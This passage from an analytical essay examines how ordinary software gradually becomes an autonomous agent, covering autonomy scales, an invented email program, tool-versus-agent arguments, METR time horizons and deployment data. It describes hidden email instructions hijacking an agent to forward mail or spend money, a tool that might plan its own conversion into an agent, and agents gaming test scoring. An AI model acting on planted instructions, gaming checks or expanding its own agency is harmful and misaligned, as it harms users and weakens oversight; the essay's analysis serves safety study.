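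But the extension to hidden states depends on how the goals are worded. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent that can't see that state may achieve a goal without detecting that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden world. The goals also have no deadline, so an agent can succeed by wandering at random until it reaches the right place. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Real tasks nearly always have such a penalty, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to a coding agent with a budget.

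*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Richens and colleagues show that adapting in this way requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in an unchanging environment. A program that stays useful while the websites, prices and people around it change therefore needs a better model of its environment than one that does varied work in a fixed setting.

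### Why one scale of autonomy is not enough

A program with all nine parts may still have to ask permission at every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, treats autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what the agent can do. It defines five levels by the role left to the user:

1. As *operator*, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
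2. As *collaborator*, the user shares the work and can take over at any time.
3. As *consultant*, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts.
4. As *approver*, the user mainly gives or withholds consent.
5. As *observer*, the user only watches.

Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, could handle the same research request at different levels of autonomy. At the operator level, it suggests searches and the user decides what to read. At the consultant level, it writes the plan and the report and asks the user which literature to explore further.

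They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking. An agent that has dozens of tools but asks for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy. Anyone estimating the harm an agent could do would need to know both its agency and its autonomy.

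The five levels still leave out what starts the work and whether it ever stops. A user may be an observer both for a ten-minute coding job and for a program that looks after a website all year. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to fill this gap by scoring systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including persistence over time, action on the environment and the formation of goals. Each dimension gets one score for when the system is working on a user's task and another for when it is idle. The averages were:

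| System | During a task | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi (a companion program) | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Hermes and Manus score the same during a task but differ widely when idle, because Hermes runs a nightly cycle of self-improvement. Claude Code scores higher than ChatGPT during a task and lower when idle. A single ranking would hide both facts. The scores on separate dimensions are even more informative. For example, Claude Code scored 4 for acting on its environment during a task and 0 when idle. Time horizons would not show this difference either, because they measure how long a task a system can complete once somebody has assigned it.

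The scores themselves deserve little weight because Presgraves assigned them all alone and developed Airi, the system that ranked first. He also rated Airi after eleven months of use, but rated the other systems mostly from public documents as of May 2026.

The test for the highest idle scores is also debatable. A system must produce activity from its own internal state when no message, schedule or outside event triggers it, and only Airi passed. Yet Presgraves allows a timer to wake the program, as long as the timer does not determine what the program does next. By that standard, a coding agent might also pass if a timer woke it every hour with the instruction to do whatever seemed most useful. All software runs on a machine with a clock, so nobody can remove every trigger, but an evaluator can record how much of the resulting activity a person specified in advance.

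The power to stop a program should also be listed separately. Ferreira distinguishes the authority to act on someone's behalf from the operational control that keeps a system running. A customer may control an agent's authority while a software vendor controls its operation. The customer can then withdraw the authority, but only the vendor can shut the agent down.

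## How ordinary software can gain these capacities one feature at a time

Software companies add features that customers ask for, and over several years those features can come to include all nine parts, even though few companies set out to build a program that works toward a goal for months without supervision. An invented email program shows how this can happen.

### Eight releases of an email program

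1. *Fixed rules.* The user can tell the program to move every message from a certain shop into a folder. This gives the program observation, a means of action and a trigger, since each new message starts it. The user approves every rule. The feature looks minor because the program does only what the user used to do by hand, and anyone can read the rule.
2. *A learned filter.* The developers replace the junk-mail rules with a classifier trained on messages that users marked as junk. The program now has a learned measure of which messages people want, which is a small piece of a goal. An engineering manager approves it after a test shows fewer mistakes. Users see the same junk folder as before, although nobody can read the rule any more.
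3. *Drafted replies.* A language model writes an answer, and the user edits and sends it. The model brings broad knowledge of how people respond to messages, so the program can now predict what its actions would lead to. The head of product approves the feature, with a lawyer who checks what the model's provider may do with the mail. It looks minor because nothing leaves the outbox until the user clicks "send".
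4. *Tool use on request.* The user can type "find an hour with Dana next week and book it", and a scaffold lets the model search mail, read the calendar and send messages. This adds planning and error recovery, since the model can try another hour if the first is taken. The security team approves the new permissions and the user clicks "allow". Both are comfortable because a person starts every task and sees the result.
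5. *Scheduled runs.* Many users make the same request every morning, so an engineer adds a timer. The program now has a trigger that doesn't depend on a person. A team leader approves it in an ordinary code review, because it needs no new permission and repeats what the program did yesterday.
6. *Memory across sessions.* Users complain about repeating their preferences, so the program starts to save notes. A privacy reviewer approves this after checking that users can read and delete them. It looks like a settings page that fills itself in.
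7. *A standing goal.* Some users have built up twenty scheduled instructions, and a text box now lets them write "keep the inbox clear" instead. A product manager approves the box, and the user supplies the sentence. It looks like a simplification. But the program now selects its own tasks, and it could meet the goal by answering messages, cancelling newsletters or archiving letters that nobody has read.
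8. *A budget and subtasks.* Clearing a large inbox takes many calls to the model, so the user's employer gives the program $20 a month and lets it start extra runs, such as one that chases an unpaid invoice. This supplies resources. The finance department approves it because a fixed cap looks safer than an open-ended bill.

The release at which the program becomes an agent depends on the definition. It passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test once it has tools, because it would stop using a command that began to have the wrong effect. It meets Franklin and Graesser's definition once it has a timer, because the messages it sends on Monday bring replies that it reads on Tuesday. It meets Bent's definition only once it has memory. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) likewise finds no sharp boundary between agents and other software.

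Because each reviewer compares a release with the one before it, a safeguard can disappear without anyone removing it on purpose. The security team let the program send mail because a person would be present. With the timer, the program could run with nobody present and still send mail, but the people reviewing the timer's code had no reason to revisit the security decision.

The risk from a malicious message grows in the same way. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email. When the program only drafts replies, the attacker can spoil a draft. Once the program has tools, the attacker may get it to forward private mail. Once it has a timer, this can happen while the user is asleep. If it has memory, the instructions can survive in its notes after the user has deleted the message. If it has a budget, the attacker can also use it to spend the employer's money.

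Companies rarely record these choices as decisions about autonomy. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, observe that current practice buries them in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. Before language-model agents existed, a reader of Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* had already asked in a comment how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

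### Why smooth improvement can have abrupt results

Some features have no effect until another is added. Suppose the developers had added the timer last instead of fifth. The memory, the standing goal and the budget would have had no effect between visits, because the program would have started only when the user opened it. Adding the timer, a few lines of code, would then have taken the program from no unattended work to managing the whole inbox. The finished product is the same either way, but adding the timer fifth spreads the change over four releases.

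Greater reliability can have a similar effect even when no part is missing. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A task with a 50% chance of success is therefore ln 0.5 / ln p steps long.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
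| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that short tests can hide most of the value of further progress.

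Suppose the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is then close to zero at the start, 0.6% after one year, 8% after two, 28% after three and 53% after four. A customer who wants a program that works at least half the time sees three years of failure and then a usable product, although the error rate fell at the same pace throughout.

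Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applies the same idea to measured time horizons. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. METR's figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos at 80% success would then imply a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, but 99% success only on tasks of about eight minutes. A model can therefore complete a day's work in some attempts long before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised for an hour on something important.

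In practice, many errors are repairable. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Adding error recovery can therefore help as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. But real errors are also not independent, and a single misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step, however reliable each one is.

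Long chains of steps are still a problem for recent models in at least one narrow field. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes in which each event has to cause the next. Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps. It fell more gradually when the model ran in the Claude Code scaffold, but at 13 steps it was still only about a fifth of the score on short tasks. The score of GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold declined least. These scores are not success probabilities, so they can't test the formula directly, but they suggest that the surrounding software affects how much a model's performance declines as tasks get longer.

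### Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents

One proposal for keeping advanced AI safe is to build only tools rather than agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished the two by their last instruction. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action.

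The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable because agents are better at both acting and learning. The argument about acting has three premises.

*People slow the process down.* Suppose a trading program takes 30 seconds to prepare an order and a person takes another 30 to check it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only one second, removing the person makes the process 31 times as fast, so the incentive to remove them grows as the software improves. But faster software can also do more damage before anyone intervenes. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 before its staff could stop the orders caused by a faulty software update.

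*People eventually add more mistakes than they remove.* In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

*Customers want results rather than advice.* A driver who asks for directions wants to be at the destination. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

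On learning, Gwern argues that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act and, with enough experience, can learn when acting helps. He argues that it will usually do better, because choosing what to compute and what to learn from is itself a kind of action. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. It needs on the order of a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but ten if each test splits the remaining range in half.

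Gwern finds such choices at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to attend to and how long to compute. A training program can choose examples and settings, and a search program can design the network. At the outermost level, a system can act on an environment and learn from the result. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

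Developments since then support the case about acting. The leading companies now sell agents that edit files, run commands and use websites, and customers buy them. The case about learning has held up in training but shows less about deployment. Every transformer uses attention, including one that only predicts text and does nothing between requests, so a model can select what to attend to without being able to act on the world. K2-Horizon learned by acting in a software sandbox, but a company can still use it just to answer one question at a time.

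Still, this kind of training makes it easier to turn the tool into an agent. A model that has practised with simulated search engines and command lines already has most of an agent's skills, and a developer only has to connect it to real ones.

### Armstrong's argument about the best plan

Armstrong argues that a tool's advice could itself lead people to turn the tool into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, using only the resources that the person controls. Those resources include the tool, which may be the most useful of them. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might not include this as an explicit step. It could have this effect as a side result, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do what it recommends.

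Commenters objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent that carries on, because doing so would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the tool, not the plan. The tool can stop after giving one answer even if that answer describes an agent.

A mild version of this is plausible with the email program. If a user asks the tool-using release for the best way to keep an inbox clear, it may well recommend a daily run, saved preferences and a standing instruction. The program would need no hidden motive to give this good advice, and the user would still have to accept it.

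The general argument also assumes that the tool searches a huge range of plans and ranks them only by how well they achieve the goal. If the ranking also counts the risk of losing control, or the user's wish to make the decisions, the plan in which the tool becomes an agent may no longer rank first. Today's language models do not search this exhaustively, although training them on the outcomes of tasks moves them in that direction. Armstrong called the general case a "somewhat weaker argument" and accepted that it was unclear how far a toy example would apply to real systems. The suggestion that a tool might hide its plan depends on whether a system can come to pursue goals nobody gave it.

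### Drexler's comprehensive services

Drexler's 2019 report describes the fullest alternative, a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In it, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services rather than to any one agent. One service translates, another designs circuits, and others develop and test new services. Together they can eventually do everything a general agent could do.

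According to this argument, companies and armies pay for particular results, such as cars that drive themselves and designs that work, and no single job requires every ability at once. Producing such services does not require a self-improving agent either, on this view, because AI research consists of many separate tasks that specialised systems can automate one by one while people direct the process. If that is enough to speed up progress, a self-modifying agent adds risk and little value. Separate services also allow checks that a single agent would not, because developers can test each component, limit its information and resources, and have competing systems criticise its output.

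Drexler expects people to be left out of some decisions, since missile defence and fast trading favour direct control by software. But a government choosing a long-term strategy has time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. People can deliberate for years over a nuclear strategy, even one that calls for an immediate response. Decision-makers would therefore keep strategic control while giving up tactical control.

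The report also does not call the services safe. People could use them to build dangerous agents, and Drexler thought that someone probably would unless others actively prevented it. Services connected to each other might also behave like an agent that nobody intended.

Much of this matches what companies have built. Programs call models as components when needed. Specialised subagents did better than general-purpose ones in tests by Hu and colleagues. The development process also looks more like automated research than like one program rewriting itself.

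Drexler's prediction about cost has been less accurate. He expected a general agent to require conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary engineering. Instead, the same large models now translate, write code and plan, and a scaffold as simple as mini-SWE-agent can turn one into a competent programming agent. Once a company has a general model, an agent is often the cheapest service to build.

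The email program also shows how a service can outgrow its limits. Drexler's safer services have tasks bounded in time and resources. Booking one meeting is such a task, but "keep the inbox clear" has no end date. A monthly budget that renews automatically limits the rate of spending but not the total.

*The Resource Frame*, which Drexler revised in January 2026, argues that a capable model need not have any drive to preserve itself, because training keeps parameters that perform well on tasks, whereas evolution kept only organisms that survived. Drexler calls the model's default behaviour responsive agency, meaning that it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task. For large projects, he suggests using separate systems to plan, carry out bounded tasks and assess the results, with people making the choices. He notes that he only has to show that some such arrangement works, while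 his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous. This is a fair answer to the claim that danger is inevitable, but it does not show which arrangement companies will choose.

### Barak's forklift

*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Barak, 2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which multiplies its driver's strength. A weak person with a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the driver and forklift together. Similarly, a model can supply intelligence to whoever uses it without having goals of its own.

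Barak notes that developers used the vast majority of compute to train models to continue text, and only a little to turn them into useful assistants. If intelligence comes mostly from compute, most of an agent's intelligence comes from a static text predictor. Many agents can share that predictor, so Barak thinks a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than one dominated by a single agent.

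Reinforcement learning has weakened the claim about compute. If a checker accepts one attempt in ten, reinforcement learning on about 3.5 trillion accepted tokens would take as much compute as pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Training on prediction still has to come first, because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

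The rest of the comparison has held up well. Thousands of products now call the same few models, and in the email program the model that drafts replies can be the same one that later pursues a standing goal. This is little reason to expect agents to be rare. If the static model supplies most of the intelligence, then adding a driver takes very little work, and Barak acknowledges that the driver can be an AI system made with fine-tuning or a prompt.

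### Commercial pressure in both directions

AI companies have been open about wanting to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and xAI each announced an age of agents. The page attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm. These announcements are partly advertising, so they are better evidence of what companies wanted to sell than of what customers wanted.

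The economic gains could be very large. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extremes. In the first, AI only assists people. In the second, it can replace them and make copies of itself, and the economy grows faster than in the first by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, or 2.6 at the median.

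Most of that gap follows from the model's assumptions. Without agents, the size of the human population limits growth, and agents remove that limit. The model also assumes that agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing. Its results for partial adoption are more informative. Growth is at least 25 points higher when agents make up 90% or more of the research workforce, but the gain is much smaller when they make up a smaller share. As in Gwern's trading example, most of the benefit appears only when few people remain in the process.

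Individual customers seem more cautious. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would hand over to a system that could do them completely. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

| Area | None of the task | The entire task |
|---|---|---|
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |
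| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Communication, which includes email, had the highest share of people who wanted to hand over the entire task, at 25.3%. Many written answers described an agent that does most of the work and leaves the final commitment to the user. One person wanted it to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming".

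The survey supports the view that buyers currently want bounded agency, but it doesn't show that this preference will last. Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with almost half a point more delegation, and people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it. These are correlations, but if trust rises as agents become more reliable, people will probably want to delegate more. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. The sums at stake were also modest, with a median of $5 a month and $0 in 30.5% of the answers.

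*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives a way to combine these pressures. It treats autonomy as a privilege with a budget and recommends the plan that maximises

V − λC − μL − νH

where V is the expected value of the work, C the cost of computing, L the expected loss from failures and H the human attention that the plan uses. The weights λ, μ and ν set how much each cost matters. Human attention pushes toward autonomy, and the loss from failures pushes against it.

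Suppose a worker paid $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check an outgoing email, which costs 25 cents, and catches every mistake. If a mistake costs $10, checking is worthwhile only while the program gets more than 2.5% of messages wrong. If a mistake costs $1,000, as it might in a contract negotiation, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.025%. A company that follows this calculation will stop checking routine replies long before it stops checking messages about contracts. The demand for bounded agency is therefore compatible with the pressure for more autonomy, because the company can stop checking one kind of message at a time as errors become rarer.

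### The human decision at every step

In the email example, people approve every feature and write the standing goal. Someone could have refused the timer, or made the permission to send mail expire whenever the user was away. The user can still delete the sentence about the inbox or switch the program off. The example shows how people can end up with an autonomous program without anyone deciding to build one. It does not show that software becomes autonomous by itself, that the later releases had to follow from the earlier ones, or that a program with a standing goal will acquire others.

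It is also an invented case, chosen because the features arrive in a convenient order. Finding out how often real users turn on such features would require usage data. The leading AI companies don't fit this gradual account very well, since they train and advertise their models as agents. It is more useful for understanding the much larger number of companies that connect those models to existing products.

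Such companies could make the decision explicit. Arora and colleagues propose that a development team first write down why a task needs an agent rather than something simpler, then specify what the agent may do at each level of authority, who oversees it and how people take back control. For the email program, a good time to do this would be when the timer is added. The timer is a small piece of code, but the security team had approved the permission to send mail on the understanding that somebody would be present.

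## How much autonomy deployed systems have and use

What a system can do unaided, what its users permit and what it does in practice can differ widely, so each needs to be measured separately. For example, an office might install an agent that could do a full day's programming alone, but require someone to approve each command and use it mostly for requests that take under a minute. Evaluators measure ability with test tasks. Most of the evidence on what users permit and what systems do in practice comes from the companies that run the software.

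### Measuring ability by human working time

The usual measure of ability is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
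2. An AI agent attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for any that gamed the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Then h is four hours and b is 1, and the curve predicts success on 20% of 16-hour tasks. (With a constant chance of failure per minute of work, it would be 6%.) The agent would reach 99% only on tasks of under two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could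 distort the result.

When an agent with a four-hour horizon completes a task that takes people four hours, it typically works several times faster than they do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about even on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

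The human times are also often longer than someone who already knew the project would need, because the people METR hires have never seen the task's files before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer.

### How fast the horizon grows

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The doubling times depend on which models the trend includes:

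| Models released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days and 17-fold if they double every 89 days, so forecasts even two years ahead depend heavily on which period's trend the forecaster extends.

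In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours after the correction.

### Why long tasks are poorly measured

That 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The test had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. When a model fails at so few tasks, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time depends on a handful of results. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos, METR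 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time too.

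Another problem is that a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's fixed relationship between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, may therefore result from using human time as the scale. This can't explain the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes.

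Cotra doubts that the measure will still make sense for tasks of several weeks. Five people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project can usually be split into parts, and a year-long one almost always can. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a larger project while others did its parts, and they could keep going on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

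### The newest results and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer and more varied test that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, roughly tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times in the new test are estimates.

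The update also includes tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

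Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original test (also noted by Newsroom America). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal puts the horizons for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

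Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, because a file was missing or the idea was unsound. Suppose 15% of requests in the earlier example are impossible, whatever their length. The 50% horizon then drops from four hours to 2.8 hours, but the 80% horizon drops from an hour to 15 minutes. Impossible requests can therefore produce a large gap at 80%, though not a 33-fold one in this example. Naam's comparison also includes any error in converting benchmark scores to horizons, since METR did not measure those horizons directly.

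Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the finished work of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A week-long horizon on well-specified software tasks evidently does not mean that a manager can leave an agent alone with a week's worth of ordinary work.

### What users permit and what agents do

The most detailed public evidence on permission is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, mostly from other companies' products that use Anthropic's models. It also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions, including a sample of 500,000. Claude, rather than a person, classified the records because of privacy rules.

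In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

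By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The two findings are consistent because users who turn approvals off can no longer stop a mistake by refusing a command, so they have to watch the agent and interrupt it.

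Supervision was less common on harder work. Outside Claude Code, people had some involvement in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement could be too high or too low, because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none, and Anthropic could not see its customers' later reviews.

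### Whether agents have unused capacity

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. One reason it gives is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas it would expect a jump with each new model if ability alone set their length. But users do not all switch models on the same day, and the published curve is a seven-day average, so some smoothing would occur anyway. The longest turns also got shorter after mid-January, though the models had not got worse. This is better evidence that ability isn't the only influence, but it doesn't show that longer turns would have succeeded.

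Anthropic also contrasts the 99.9th percentile, about 42 minutes by then, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two are not directly comparable. The first is the agent's running time and the second is the time a person would need, and this difference could account for the whole gap. An agent seven times as fast as a person would do five hours of human work in 43 minutes. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which few users would accept. If success fell with task length as in the earlier example, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. People who need that reliability might have little unused capacity.

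Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, and a better model needs fewer corrections, so these figures don't show that the August model could have managed with less help.

The approval data are stronger evidence, because new and experienced users can choose the same models. If beginners check commands mainly because that is the default, the agent could safely do more without their approval. But the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These users are unusually keen, and people who got poor results from the agent would be less likely to reach 750 sessions. Following the same people over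 time would reduce this problem. A better test would randomly assign some new users to automatic approval, then compare the finished work and the damage in each group.

Deployed systems therefore seem likely to have unused capacity for autonomy in routine programming, where tests catch most mistakes and many approvals are a formality. The evidence is much weaker for long or poorly specified work. Turns may also be short because many people only want a small change to a file.

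Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and eight when the user kept control of execution.

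Agents also took more actions per prompt when the user knew the subject, about 12 for an expert compared with about five for a novice. An agent's autonomy therefore depends partly on how well the user can describe the job.

Neither study has much data on programs that run unattended. The measurements of turns, approvals and decisions all come from interactive sessions. The later study leaves out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity and which would include a coding agent that a timer starts every night. The tool-call sample contains some unattended work, including routine system checks, email monitoring and cryptocurrency trading, which Claude rated between 7.5 and 8 out of 10 for autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

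### Personal agents that run all the time

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously in the background on the user's computer, became popular quickly. It takes instructions through messaging apps and can use files, email, calendars and web accounts. It can also add to its abilities by installing skills that other people wrote or by changing its own code. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), over 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it by May 2026, making it the sixth most-bookmarked project there five months after its first code appeared.

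Bookmarks measure interest more than use. *ASTELD* (2026) cites scans from late March that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, although the designers meant the program to accept only local connections. The scans don't count users either, because one person can run several copies or forget about one, and a correctly configured copy wouldn't appear. *After the Party* (2026) followed OpenClaw's public registry of skills, which nearly doubled in size between March and July. Downloads stayed concentrated on a few skills, so the registry's growth is weak evidence of what a typical agent can do. Tens of thousands of the listed skills contained signs that they run system commands and use the network.

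None of these figures measures how much OpenClaw does between messages from its owner. It may do little on its default settings. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested the program as installed, with its own mailbox, a Google account and stored logins for shops. When new mail arrived, its standard email trigger summarised the message for the user and never replied. The agent had the tools and access to reply, so changing a setting or adding a sentence of instructions might be enough to make it handle mail itself.

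### Accounts, money and staying online

Some of what keeps an always-on agent running requires no intelligence. For decades, operating systems have been able to restart background programs after a crash or a power cut. Paying for computing power and keeping access to accounts are harder, and deployed agents still depend on people for both. OpenClaw needs its owner's keys to a model provider and logins to everything else. Of the times Claude Code stopped itself, 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access.

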